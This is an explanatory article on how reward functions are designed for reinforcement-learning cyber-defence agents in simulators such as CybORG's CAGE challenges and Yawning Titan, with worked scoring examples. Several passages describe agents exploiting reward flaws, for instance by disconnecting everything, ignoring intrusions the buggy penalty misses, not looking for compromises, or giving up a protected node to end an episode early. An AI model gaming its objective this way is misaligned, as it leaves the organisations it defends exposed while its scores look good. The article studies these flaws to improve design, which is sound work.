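# Reward design for cyber-defence agents: compromise, lost service and the cost of repair

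## What a cyber-defence agent does and how a reward trains it

Autonomous cyber defence is the use of software agents that respond to an intrusion in a computer network without waiting for a human analyst. This use of AI is newer than detecting attacks. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) found in *Autonomous Cyber Defence* that most AI in security went into detection, which leaves a person to decide how to respond to an alert. The main method for building agents that make this decision themselves is reinforcement learning. The designers write a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number after each action, instead of specifying what the agent should do in each situation. Training then adjusts the agent to maximise the total of those numbers.

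The agent therefore learns to do whatever earns the most reward. An agent that loses points only for infected machines can score well by shutting down the whole network, while one that loses points only for outages has no reason to clean an infected server that still answers its users. A usable reward has to penalise both infections and outages, and usually repairs as well. Much of the difficulty lies in deciding how large each penalty should be.

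### An intrusion and the possible responses

In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trace one attack through an eight-machine network they built to resemble a mid-size company's. The intruder breaks into a public web server through a flaw in a WordPress backup tool. The server raises a single alert, which looks like the alerts for every other malformed request that morning. The intruder then guesses a weak password on the network's time server, rewrites a maintenance script that runs with full administrator ("root") rights, finds the database credentials in a file and copies out the tables.

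Ordinary work continues during the attack. An administrator's health check scans ports just as an attacker would, and a backup job opens a remote session on the time server while the intruder is logged in there. The defence agent can see how many alerts each machine has raised, whether the machine is up and whether a trap has been triggered, but not which machines the intruder controls.

Every five seconds the agent can act or wait. Quarantining the web server at the first alert would have stopped the attack but also cut off everyone using the site. A reboot removes malware held in memory but ends users' sessions. A fake login service on the time server would catch a greedy intruder but scare off a cautious one. More detailed logging doesn't disrupt users, but it doesn't stop an intruder either. Waiting does no harm until the database is compromised.

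### States, observations and rewards

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop of 25 specialists, applies the formal description from general reinforcement-learning theory to networks. At each time step, the network is in some state, meaning everything that is true of it, including which machines the attacker holds. The agent takes an action, the network moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward. The states, actions, probabilities, rewards and a discount factor γ (a number from 0 to 1) make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, earlier history adds no information about what happens next.

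A real defender never sees the full state. It gets only a partial, noisy observation, which makes the problem a *partially observable* Markov decision process. The observation can be very limited. Help Net Security's *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (2026) describes an agent that researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm trained to protect a replica of an industrial control network. Every 30 seconds the agent receives six packet counts. From these it has to judge how far an intruder has progressed and decide whether to reset a supervisory computer or a running water-tank process. A reset can briefly interrupt the plant.

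The agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes is its policy. In practice this is usually a neural network, often a tiny one: the winning entry in one of the field's main competitions, CAGE 2, had 20,938 adjustable numbers in all its networks together, by Lohn and colleagues' count. Training starts with an agent that acts more or less at random. An algorithm compares the rewards that followed different choices and makes the more profitable choices likelier. The quantity that it tries to raise is the expected value of the discounted sum of future rewards:

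G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ at 0.99, a penalty 100 steps later counts for about 37% of its original size. With γ at 0.9 it counts for almost nothing, so an agent trained that way has little reason to prevent slow attacks.

Most training also divides time into episodes. An episode is a run of steps, often of fixed length, after which the network returns to its starting condition. Episodes keep the sums of rewards finite and give the agent many fresh starts, but Hicks and colleagues warn that they also bias agents towards short-term wins. A working network does not reset after a hundred steps, and a patient attacker may sit in one for months before doing anything.

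### Cyber gyms and the agents in them

Learning by trial and error is slow and involves many mistakes, which are undesirable on a working network. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained their agents on 2 million simulated transitions. Their test network of real operating systems supplied new events every 30 seconds, so gathering the same amount of experience there would have taken nearly two years.

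Researchers therefore train the agent in a cyber gym, a simulated network that takes an action from the agent and returns an observation and a reward. A gym can contain three kinds of agent. The blue agent is the defender and usually the only one that learns. The red agent is the attacker, which follows a fixed script in most gyms. Green agents simulate legitimate users, though some gyms leave them out. This omission matters for the reward because, as Hicks and colleagues point out, a blue agent trained without simulated users may learn to defend well while wrecking normal traffic.

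The best-known simulator is CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym), which Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group released in 2021. It is used to run the CAGE challenges (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation), a series of public contests sponsored by The Technical Cooperation Programme (TTCP). *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes TTCP as a collaboration between the UK, the USA, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Much of the published evidence on reward design comes from two of the challenges.

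CAGE 2, from 2022, has a single blue agent defending a factory network of 13 machines. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the set-up. Red begins each episode with root access on one user's machine and tries to reach the operational server, where it can use the Impact action to disrupt the service that the factory depends on. To take over a machine, red must find it, identify the services it runs, exploit one of them and then raise its privileges. One scripted attacker, B-line, knows the network beforehand and takes the shortest route. Another, Meander, works through the network one part at a time. A third does nothing, which tests whether blue can recognise that no attack is under way. Blue chooses among 145 actions, counting each combination of action and target, and its observation is a string of 52 bits, four for each machine,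 according to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026).

CAGE 4, from 2024, is larger. The organisers' guide, TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, describes five blue agents that defend separate parts of a military network whose size changes from episode to episode. Green agents work on every host, where they raise false alerts and occasionally let red in by opening a phishing email. The penalties for disruption change across the mission's three phases. Actions take time, and blue cannot cancel an action it has started.

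| Blue action | What it does | Effect on legitimate users | Steps in CAGE 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collects alerts from across the network; runs by default | None | 1 |
| Analyse | Examines one host for malware | None | 2 |
| Deploy a decoy | Sets up a fake service that raises an alert when red touches it | None; green agents never use it | 2 |
| Remove | Stops the processes that monitoring has flagged as malicious | Slight, if the flags are right | 3 |
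| Restore | Returns the host to a known good condition | Nobody can work on the host meanwhile | 5 |
| Isolate | Cuts connections; in CAGE 4, blocks traffic between two zones | Anyone who needs the connection loses it | 1 |

In CAGE 2, remove fails once red has root access to the machine. Restore still works then, but it carries a larger penalty. A defender can avoid that penalty by using remove before red gains root access.

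Yawning Titan, which the UK government developed, is far more abstract. Andrew, Spillard and colleagues (2022), in *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation*, introduce it as a graph: each node is a host, each edge a possible connection, and there are no operating systems, protocols or passwords. Blue can scan for intruders, make a node less vulnerable, clear red out of it, reset it, isolate it, reconnect it or add a deceptive node. Red moves first at each step and blue answers. Unless the scenario guarantees success, red's chance of taking a node, in per cent, is

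100 × skill² / (skill + 1 − vulnerability)

with both quantities between 0 and 1. An attacker of skill 0.5 has a 25% chance against a node of vulnerability 0.5, and about 42% if the vulnerability is 0.9. The crudeness is deliberate, because it lets researchers change the network or the rules quickly and train on modest hardware. CybORG is more detailed but still a long way from the real job. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) notes that its action list lacks the range that human defenders have.

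### The reward in three parts

The reward functions in these gyms differ a good deal, but most of them fit one pattern, or leave out a piece of it:

reward = − (w₁ × compromise loss) − (w₂ × service loss) − (w₃ × action cost)

Compromise loss covers the machines the attacker controls and the damage done from them. Service loss covers what legitimate users cannot do, whether the attacker or the defender caused the outage. Action cost penalises the defender's own actions, especially restoring a machine. The weights w₁ to w₃ set how much each term counts relative to the others, such as how many lost connections or how many repairs count as much as one infected laptop.

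Hicks and colleagues give a typical small example: −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for leaving things alone. This reward has no term for users, so the penalty for restoring a host has to stand in for the disruption that restoring causes. CAGE 2 does much the same, whereas CAGE 4 penalises the defender directly when a green agent cannot work. Nyberg and colleagues instead penalise the defender for every machine whose data the attacker can reach, according to how confidential and critical the data is, and for every machine that the defender has switched off, according to how badly its users need it. The penalty for blocking a machine's traffic to other parts of the network is half the penalty for switching it off.

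The reward needs to include some penalty for defensive action. Andrew and colleagues penalise both of their agent's actions, restoring and isolating, to rule out trivial solutions such as disconnecting every node. They add that disconnecting everything is sometimes right in a hostile enough environment, and the reward's weights determine when. The following sections cover each of the three losses, then the weights.

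An agent can be judged by a different measure from the reward that trained it, but in the CAGE challenges the two are nearly identical. The CAGE 2 organisers ran each entry for 1,000 episodes against each attacker at each of three episode lengths (30, 50 and 100 steps) and added up the rewards. The CAGE 4 leaderboard shows only the mean reward over 100 episodes of 500 steps. Two agents can both average −100 even if one lost its points to intruders and the other to its own repairs. Hicks and colleagues argue that average reward measures only how well an agent has optimised the reward function, and provides no independent evidence of whether that function was right. They recommend using the simulator's record of what actually happened to see which hosts were attacked, how often, and where the blue agent directed its actions.

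### Deployment in late 2026

Automated response already exists in production. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, November 2026), an audit of the CAGE 4 benchmark, describes playbooks, which are hand-written rules that isolate or rebuild a machine without human involvement when a known attack signature appears. Rice and colleagues know of no production defender whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. Little had changed since June 2023, when Lohn and colleagues found no autonomous cyber-defence system in operational use.

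The UK government's defence laboratory, Dstl, funded a programme on autonomous cyber defence from March 2022 to March 2025. The contractor Frazer-Nash says the programme showed that autonomous response on real networks is feasible and identified the main obstacles. One aim was to move an agent from a simulator to real machines. Hicks and colleagues report that this had some success but took a lot of engineering. Du and Kiekintveld train for three days on virtual machines that run real software, without a separate simulator, but the attackers and users are still scripts.

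The cyber-range test by Nyberg and colleagues gives the most concrete idea of how far learned agents are from practical use. They ran an automated attacker for two hours at a time on a network of 37 virtual machines with simulated staff at work. The better of their two learned agents lost on average about 8,600 points to a wide-ranging attacker and 5,800 to one that headed straight for its target. A simple rule that reacted to every alert lost more, about 12,200 and 9,500. Five people with experience in reading logs, using the same two defensive actions, lost only about 2,900 against either attacker, mainly because they ignored false alarms. Five is a small group, but the margin is wide. Doing nothing also lost about 2,900 against the direct attacker, because that attacker took few valuable machines and the scoring penalised outages heavily. Nyberg and colleagues call their approach far from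 practical for a real organisation, and they doubt that a single number can reflect everything users and operators need.

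## Penalties for compromised machines

To penalise compromise, a designer has to define it, decide when the penalty applies and set an amount for each machine. Whatever the designer chooses, some attacks will incur a large penalty and others none, and the agent has no incentive to stop the unpenalised ones.

### What counts as a compromise

The penalty can start when an intruder exploits a service (which often gives only an ordinary user's access), gains root, or starts doing damage. In CAGE 2 it starts at root access, and the penalty for Impact is much larger.

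A CAGE 2 agent still has a reason to respond to user-level access, because training also counts future losses. Kiely and colleagues explain that red's attempt to gain root on an exploited machine always succeeds unless blue removes red first. An exploited server is therefore one step away from losing the agent points, and the agent can learn that connection. This incentive depends on the attacker going on to seek root. The agent would lose no points if an intruder only copied files that an ordinary account could open.

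Other models allow finer distinctions. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (2024) bases the penalty for an intrusion on the machine's zone and the intruder's level of access, so user-level access can carry its own penalty. In *CyGym* (2025), a simulator built on game theory, the attacker's gain from a device depends on its level of access and on whether the device holds sensitive data. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) rewards its attacker for reading or modifying a host's data, by amounts based on the host's confidentiality and integrity scores. A defender penalised on that basis would lose points when an intruder read or modified data, but not while the intruder sat idle.

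### The CAGE 2 formula

Kiely and colleagues give the CAGE 2 reward as

reward = − 0.1 × (H − 1) − S − R − 10 × I

H is the number of hosts on which red has root access, counting users' machines and the three operational hosts. S is the number of servers on which red has root access. R is 1 if blue has used restore and 0 otherwise, and I is 1 if red has carried out Impact on the operational server. The simulator calculates the reward at every step.

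Published descriptions of this formula differ. Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues (2025), in *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*, list penalties for a "breach", which could include user-level access. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) applies the 10-point penalty when red compromises the operational server, whether or not it disrupts anything. Under that description, the defender loses 10 points a step when an intruder holds the server without disrupting it, compared with 1 point under Kiely and colleagues' formula. Kiely and colleagues' version is safer to follow because they work for the organisation that released CybORG, and because Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the penalties the same way.

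The invented episode below shows how the points add up. Red acts before blue within each step, which is the standard order in CAGE 2 according to *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026). If a row covers several steps, its figures are totals.

| Step | What happens | Hosts | Servers | Restore | Impact | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Red scans the users' subnet and exploits a second user's machine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
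| 4 | Red gains root on that machine | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 5–6 | Red scans and exploits an enterprise server | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 7 | Red gains root on the enterprise server | −0.1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |
| 8–9 | Red scans and exploits the operational server | −0.2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2.2 |
| 10 | Red gains root on the operational server | −0.1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2.1 |
| 11 | Red carries out Impact | −0.1 | −2 | 0 | −10 | −12.1 |
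| 12 | Red repeats Impact, then blue restores the operational server | −0.1 | −1 | −1 | −10 | −12.1 |
| Total | | −0.9 | −8 | −1 | −20 | −29.9 |

Two steps of disruption account for two-thirds of the loss, while the user's machine, which red held for nine steps, accounts for 3%. Blue could have used the remove action on the enterprise server at step 6, when red had exploited it but did not yet have root access. By then blue had lost 0.3 points.

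Because each Impact carries such a large penalty, it is hard to tell from an average score how often Impact happened. Foley and Highnam (2022), in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, describe the agent that won CAGE 1, which used the same penalties. The agent's worst average score was −8.09, over 100-step episodes. They note that a compromised operational server loses the agent 10 points a step, and conclude that on average their agent never let red compromise it. This doesn't follow, because if red carried out Impact 40 times in one episode out of 50 and never in the others, the average would fall by only 8 points.

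### Weighting the machines

In CAGE 2, the penalty for a compromised server is ten times that for a host, and one Impact is penalised as much as ten steps of root access to a server. All enterprise servers carry the same penalty. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) similarly uses a single compromise penalty for each subnet. A real subnet might contain both a payroll database and a print server, and an agent trained with equal penalties would have no reason to protect the database first.

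In principle, a machine's penalty only needs to reflect the harm done on that machine, even if attackers can use it to reach others. If losing a gateway leads to the loss of three servers, the agent receives the penalties for the servers later, and training can trace them back to the gateway. This requires that the agent takes account of penalties far enough ahead and that the attackers it trains against use the gateway.

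### Why the attacker keeps one machine

Red already holds one machine, User0, when a CAGE 2 episode begins, and no blue action can remove red from it. Foley and colleagues explain that this rule prevents trivial defences. Without it, blue could restore User0 on the first step, lose one point and face no attacker for the rest of the episode.

The "− 1" in the formula cancels the penalty for User0. Without it, every agent would lose 0.1 points a step, or 10 points over 100 steps, whatever it did. The ranking would stay the same, but a perfect score would no longer be zero. With the correction, an agent scores zero if red never gains root on another machine and blue never uses restore. Foley and Highnam's CAGE 1 agent scored zero every time against the attacker that takes no action.

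*CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) points out that User0 does not work as a normal user's machine, so no legitimate user suffers from the arrangement. But because blue can push red back to User0 but never evict it, the agent gets no practice in finding and closing an intruder's original way in, which a real response team would have to do.

### Charging at every step or only once

With a penalty at every step, the total penalty for a compromise grows with its length, so an earlier repair avoids more of it. In CAGE 2, the penalty for a server that red holds for 20 steps is 20 points. Discounting limits the total. Valued at the start of the compromise, a penalty of 1 point per step that never ends adds up to 100 points at γ = 0.99 but only 10 at γ = 0.9, the same as the penalty for one immediate Impact.

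A one-off penalty applies only when red takes a machine, so the agent has no direct reason to clean the machine afterwards. Cleaning may even lose points if red is likely to return, as it is when it has a foothold that blue can't remove. Suppose red retakes a cleaned machine every five steps. Over 50 steps, an agent that leaves red alone incurs the penalty once, while an agent that keeps cleaning incurs it ten times.

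A per-step penalty can be too small for quick theft. If an intruder takes over a database server, copies the tables and leaves within two steps, the agent loses only 2 points, although the organisation cannot get the data back. A one-off penalty suits this harm better. A reward can include both, with a penalty for each step of access and a separate one when the attacker takes the data.

### Proportions, thresholds and single large penalties

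Some designers reward the agent for what it keeps. Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, trained agents in Yawning Titan with a reward equal to the share of nodes that red does not hold:

reward = (N − C) / N

N is the number of nodes and C the number compromised. A clean network earns 1 point per step, or 100 over a 100-step episode. The formula is simple and works for a network of any size, but it weights every node equally, so compromising the one machine that matters lowers the reward no more than compromising a spare laptop.

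Penalising the share of nodes compromised also makes scores hard to compare between networks of different sizes. Agents that Symes Thompson and colleagues trained and tested on 10-node networks averaged 93.8 points, and those trained and tested on 20-node networks averaged 96.2. The agents on the larger networks scored higher even though an average of about 0.75 nodes were compromised at a time, against 0.62 on the smaller networks.

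As Bates and colleagues summarise it, Yawning Titan's own reward gives no penalty for compromised nodes until the red agent holds more than 30% of the network. Above that threshold, it subtracts 1 point per step for every compromised node. In a 50-node network, the penalty therefore jumps from 0 to 16 points per step when the 16th node is compromised.

The agent receives no penalty under this rule when an attacker takes a few machines and then stops spreading, even if one of them is the most valuable in the network. Since Yawning Titan also penalises repairs, the agent scores better by leaving that attacker alone. If the attacker keeps spreading, the agent has a reason to act, but only enough to stay below the threshold. An organisation that expects to have a few infected laptops at any time might accept this, but one worried about espionage shouldn't. Bates and colleagues find no clear justification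 for the size of Yawning Titan's penalties. The simplified versions they built for their own experiments penalise the agent from the first compromised node.

A single large penalty for losing a high-value node gives the agent a reason to defend against an attacker who heads for the most important machine. Symes Thompson and colleagues borrowed a share-based reward from Collyer and colleagues, who they report also deducted 100 points for such a loss and added 100 if the episode reached its maximum length. If this is the only penalty, the agent loses no points when an attacker takes every machine except the protected one. The penalty is also the same whether the attacker holds the protected machine for one step or for the rest of the episode.

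Collyer and colleagues, like Andrew and colleagues, also end the episode when the agent loses the high-value node. Combined with per-step penalties, this can give the agent a reason to lose the node deliberately. Suppose that compromised machines incur a penalty of 5 points a step with 60 steps left. The agent would lose 300 points by holding out, but only 100 by giving up the high-value node and ending the episode, so it would do best to give the node up. The share-based reward avoids this problem because it is never negative, so ending early can only forfeit points.

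Bonuses for surviving an episode also fail to penalise some compromises. In its Yawning Titan experiments, *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* gave 100 points for reaching step 500 without losing every host. The agent would still earn the full bonus if the attacker took all but one host. Dstl's *Source code for yawning_titan.game_modes.components.rewards* includes an option to scale the final bonus by the share of the network that the defender controls at the end. This lowers the bonus if the attacker still holds machines on the last step, but not if the attacker held half the network earlier and then lost it.

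### Penalties for intrusions the agent cannot see

All these formulas need a count of compromised machines, which a simulator can supply because it tracks everything red does. For each node, Yawning Titan stores both whether red has compromised it and whether blue knows. In CAGE 2, blue loses points for every machine on which red has root access, even if blue has seen no sign of an attack there.

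Basing the penalty on the true state is sensible for training. If only detected compromises counted, the agent could improve its score by not looking for them. Penalising missed intrusions as well gives it a reason to investigate machines and act on weak evidence. The agent doesn't need to see the true state to learn from this penalty, because only the training algorithm uses the reward.

On a real network, nobody knows exactly how many machines are compromised. Bates and colleagues note that their own evaluation score, which also counts compromises that begin and end within one step, depends on simulator records that no production defender has, because observation is incomplete and attackers interfere with it. The CAGE 2 reward has the same limitation, so an organisation could use it to train or evaluate an agent after deployment only in an exercise where a friendly attacker recorded every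 machine it compromised. Penalising the agent for confirmed incidents instead would again give it an incentive not to look for compromises.

### A penalty that did not always apply

Even in a simulator, the penalty may not match the true state of the machines. Emerson and colleagues reviewed the CAGE 2 code and found that only certain types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised host. They also found that the blue agent's observations missed some exploits, which made attacks on certain hosts much harder to detect. They released a corrected version of the simulator and a faster reimplementation called MiniCAGE.

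An agent trained in the original could learn to ignore some intrusions. If an exploit raises an alert but no penalty follows, the agent does best to ignore the alert and use the step for something else. Neither the written formula nor the score would reveal this habit, because the same faulty penalty is used to calculate both the training reward and the final score. The agent would look efficient unless someone checked which machines red actually held.

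The fault may affect some machines more than others, because whether the penalty works depends on how red gets in. Emerson and colleagues list five possible exploits for each of two users' machines, but only one, guessing a password for remote login, for each operational machine. They think the bugs they found probably influenced the strategies agents learned, but they do not measure by how much in their paper. The 2022 competition took place two years before they published the corrections, so some of the differences between its entries may come from how well each agent adapted to the faults. Before training, designers could check the penalties by running every exploit against a defender that does nothing and comparing the results with the simulator's record of what red controls.

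## Measuring the service that legitimate users lose

Designers can penalise lost service indirectly, with a fixed penalty for each action that tends to disrupt users, or directly, by simulating the users and penalising the agent when their work fails.

### Fixed penalties for disruptive actions

CAGE 2 uses the indirect method by giving a 1-point penalty for restore. This method is easy to build because it needs no simulated users. It also adds no randomness, and the penalty arrives at the same step as the action, so the agent quickly learns to connect the two.

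But the penalty is the same for an idle laptop as for a server that the whole factory depends on. Hicks and colleagues use nearly the same example when they warn that a reward can accidentally give the same value to very different situations. Setting separate penalties for different types of machine helps, but these still don't vary with how many people are using the machine at the time.

A fixed penalty also misses any disruption the designer didn't list. CAGE 2's formula has no penalty for the remove action, so an agent would lose no reward if it stopped a legitimate program by mistake. The only attacker-caused outage the formula counts is Impact on the operational server.

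Some contests between human defenders combine the two methods. Under ISEAGE's *Competition Rules*, written for student teams of up to eight, a team loses 75 points each time the organisers have to supply a fresh copy of a system that the team has damaged beyond recovery. A human green team also tries out the services throughout the contest, and its usability ratings make up 20% of the overall score, according to ISEAGE's *Competition Scoring Guide*.

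### Simulated users in CAGE 4

CAGE 4 measures lost service directly. At each step, every green agent, which simulates a user, works on its own host, tries to reach a service on a server, or does nothing. In one step shown in TTCP's *Agents*, a tutorial for competitors, 15 of 48 users try to reach a service, 14 work locally and 19 do nothing. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) also describes a penalty for the restore action that the organisers' guide does not list.

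A user's attempt fails if the host is down or the connection doesn't work. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (Hemberg, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that blue loses the points whether red or blue caused the failure. Blue can cause a failure by restoring a host, which takes five steps, or by blocking traffic between zones. Red can cause one with the Degrade action, which makes local work on a host fail much more often.

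Lost service counts the same whether red or the agent causes it, so the agent has to compare the outage it would create with the one it would end. If red has degraded a host so badly that its user can hardly work, restoring it loses little service for five steps and recovers a lot afterwards. CAGE 2's fixed penalty for restoring the host would be the same whether or not the user could work.

The size of each penalty depends on the user's zone and the phase of the mission. In phase 1 every mission has the same low priority. Phase 2A gives priority to deployed military network A, and phase 2B to deployed military network B. TTCP lists the values below, where each cell gives the points for failed local work, failed access to a service, and red impact or access, in that order.

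| Zone | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | −1 / −1 / −3 | −1 / −1 / −3 | −1 / −1 / −3 |
| Contractor network | 0 / −5 / −5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Restricted Zone A | −1 / −3 / −1 | −2 / −1 / −3 | −1 / −3 / −3 |
| Operational Zone A | −1 / −1 / −1 | −10 / 0 / −10 | −1 / −1 / −1 |
| Restricted Zone B | −1 / −3 / −1 | −1 / −1 / −1 | −2 / −1 / −3 |
| Operational Zone B | −1 / −1 / −1 | −1 / −1 / −1 | −10 / 0 / −10 |
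| Internet | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The third figure applies when red carries out Impact and also, according to the guide's description, when a user connects to a service that red has compromised.

The penalties are nearly symmetrical across the two missions, but Restricted Zone A still has penalties of 3 points for failed access and for red's actions while mission B is active, whereas all of Restricted Zone B's penalties are 1 point while mission A is active. Published copies of the table also differ. Hemberg and colleagues print −3 instead of −1 for failed access in Restricted Zone B during phase 2B, so anyone comparing results should check which values the simulator used.

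### One outage in two phases

Suppose three blue agents are each restoring a host. During one step, a user in Operational Zone A and a user at headquarters each try to work locally, and a user in Restricted Zone A tries to reach a service, but all three fail.

In phase 1 the agents lose 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 points. In phase 2A they lose 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 points for the same three failures. The penalty for the failure in the operational zone rises from 1 to 10, while the penalty for the one in the restricted zone falls from 3 to 1. In phase 2B the total is 5 again.

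Each blue agent defends a fixed part of the network and can't move to a more important zone, so the new priorities mainly affect when it acts. If users divide their time equally among the three activities, roughly as in the tutorial's example, a five-step restore in Operational Zone A incurs an average penalty of about 3.3 points in phase 1 and 16.7 in phase 2A. If an infection there seems likely, the agent would do better to restore the host before the mission begins. It may be unable to predict when that is, because the standard observation includes the current phase but no clock.

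The penalty for a firewall block also depends on the phase. Each phase has a policy that sets which zones may communicate, and green agents attempt only the connections it allows. In phase 2A the policy separates Restricted Zone A from the contractor network, so blocking traffic between them incurs no penalty. Phase 2B allows the connection again, and a defending agent that leaves the block in place loses 3 points whenever a user in Restricted Zone A tries to reach a service in the contractor network.

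Some losses are outside the agents' control. No blue agent defends the contractor network, and red always keeps a foothold in it. In phase 1 that network has the highest penalties in the table, and Singh and colleagues describe some of them as unavoidable, so a score below zero doesn't always mean the defenders made a mistake.

It can also be unclear which defender should lose the points. If a user at headquarters can't reach a server in another zone, the agent at either end may be at fault. CAGE 4 avoids the question by giving all five agents the same reward. In *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues compared this shared reward with individual rewards for each agent's part of the network, and with a mixture of the two. Across five training runs, the shared reward produced clearly better scores and faster learning. They suggest that agents with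 less to defend received too little feedback from individual rewards. Even so, the agents they trained often analysed a host on which red already had root access, when they needed to remove the intruder.

### Required data flows in PrimAITE

PrimAITE, one of four simulators from Dstl's research programme, offers another direct measure. Hicks and colleagues describe it as more realistic than Yawning Titan. It uses configuration files instead of green agents that decide what to do. These files mainly contain information exchange requirements, which specify the machines that need to exchange data, and patterns of life, which set out the normal and malicious activity on each node.

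Suppose a water company requires its sensor server to send readings to the control room. If the defender isolates that server, the readings stop and the requirement is no longer met. A reward based on such requirements can penalise the defender at every step until the readings resume, even if no simulated user requests one in that time. It can also give the sensor readings ten times the weight of a nightly backup. CAGE 4 can't weight two requests differently if they come from the same zone in the same phase.

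The drawback is that someone has to write the list. If the company leaves out its billing system's use of the sensor server, the agent can cut off billing without losing points. Hicks and colleagues add that training on a wide range of scenarios requires enough realistic pattern-of-life files. Some multi-objective training avoids most of this work by counting open ports, but that count shows only whether a service could respond, not whether anyone needed it.

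### Adding availability to what the agent sees

An agent may also defend services better if it can observe how they are running. Kim and Choi tested this in CAGE 2 in *Reinforcement Learning-Based APT Attack Response Technique Utilizing the Availability Status of Assets* (2023). They also gave the agent the number of running processes and the number of open sessions on each of the 13 machines.

Kim and Choi trained the defence agent for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against an attacker that knew the shortest route to the operational server. The reward gave a weight of 10 to an outage of the server's core service and also penalised each attacker session and each restore. The penalty for restoring a server was twice that for restoring a user's machine, and the penalty for restoring the operational server was three times that for a user's machine. They tried nine combinations of these penalties.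 Each cell below gives the average number of steps without the core service, then the average number of restores, over the last 50 episodes.

| Penalty per attacker session (user's machine, server) | Restore penalties 1, 2, 3 | Restore penalties 2, 4, 6 | Restore penalties 3, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1 | 19.3 / 6.3 | 41.1 / 4.5 | 27.6 / 2.7 |
| 0.2, 2 | 23.1 / 12.6 | 18.6 / 4.3 | 37.2 / 7.1 |
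| 0.3, 3 | 12.7 / 73.9 | 34.6 / 12.3 | 52.9 / 9.0 |

The shortest outage, 12.7 steps, came with almost 74 restores in 100 steps, which Kim and Choi consider impractical. They chose the middle combination because it had the lowest sum of outage steps and restores. This sum gives one restore the same weight as one step without the core service.

With those penalties, the agent that could see process and session counts lost the core service for 18.6 steps per episode. The agent without the counts lost it for 46.5 steps and carried out 14.4 more restores. Kim and Choi then tested both agents for 1,000 episodes against an attacker that explored the network one machine at a time. The outages were similar, at 15.1 steps with the counts and 18.2 without, but the agent with the counts carried out only 4.0 restores, compared with 23.6 for the other agent.

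The drop in restores is large against both attackers. The 28-step reduction in outages is less convincing, because Kim and Choi picked the penalties that worked best for the agent with the extra information and then used them for both agents. The results are also erratic. In the top row of the table, doubling the restore penalties lengthened the outage from 19.3 to 41.1 steps, but tripling them lengthened it to only 27.6. Differences between training runs could explain part of this, but Kim and Choi don't report the repeated runs needed to check.

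It is also doubtful that the agent learned to look after users. Both agents had the same reward, which did not penalise failed user requests. The new numbers help reveal an intruder, because malware starts new processes and sessions. The agent may instead have become better at finding infected machines, and so restored fewer healthy ones.

A later article, *Evaluating an Availability-Aware Reinforcement Learning–Based Defensive Policy Against Cyber Attacks* (Hamid and Mueid, 2026), repeats the result but adds no evidence for it. It reports the same design and the same nine pairs of results as the Korean study, which it does not cite. It also reports that the method shortened attacks by 279 steps, although episodes last only 100. The original figure was 27.9, so the article seems to have omitted the decimal point.

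### Random users make a noisy reward

Measuring service through simulated users makes the reward depend on what those users happen to do. If users again divide their time equally, the five-step restore in Operational Zone A during phase 2A carries an average penalty of 16.7 points. But about one time in eight the user never tries to work locally and the agent loses nothing, while about one time in five it loses 30 points or more. The agent therefore needs many examples to learn the average penalty for a restore.

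A designer could remove this source of noise by deducting the expected penalty, here 3.3 points for each step the host is down. The users could still act at random and produce realistic traffic, but their individual choices would no longer affect the penalty.

The final scores vary a great deal too. In sample output from a two-episode test in TTCP (2024), a placeholder agent averages −18,386 points with a standard deviation of about 2,905. Some of that spread comes from the attackers and from the network's changing layout. If that standard deviation were typical, an average over the official 100 episodes would have a standard error of about 290 points, so two agents whose true averages differ by a few hundred points could easily finish in the wrong order.

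Drawing conclusions from small tests is riskier still. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) put a language model in charge of one of the five CAGE 4 defenders and compared several ways of instructing it, using two episodes per experiment. GPT-4o-mini averaged −2,888 with plain instructions and −3,810 when given the role of a cybersecurity expert. But o1-mini scored higher in the expert role, averaging −3,022 compared with −3,891 for plain instructions. With so few episodes, chance could explain both differences.

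Short episodes can completely hide poor defence. Hemberg and colleagues evaluated blue teams on two runs of 75 steps each, and even some teams with randomly generated rules got a perfect score of zero. Red probably had too little time to do much damage.

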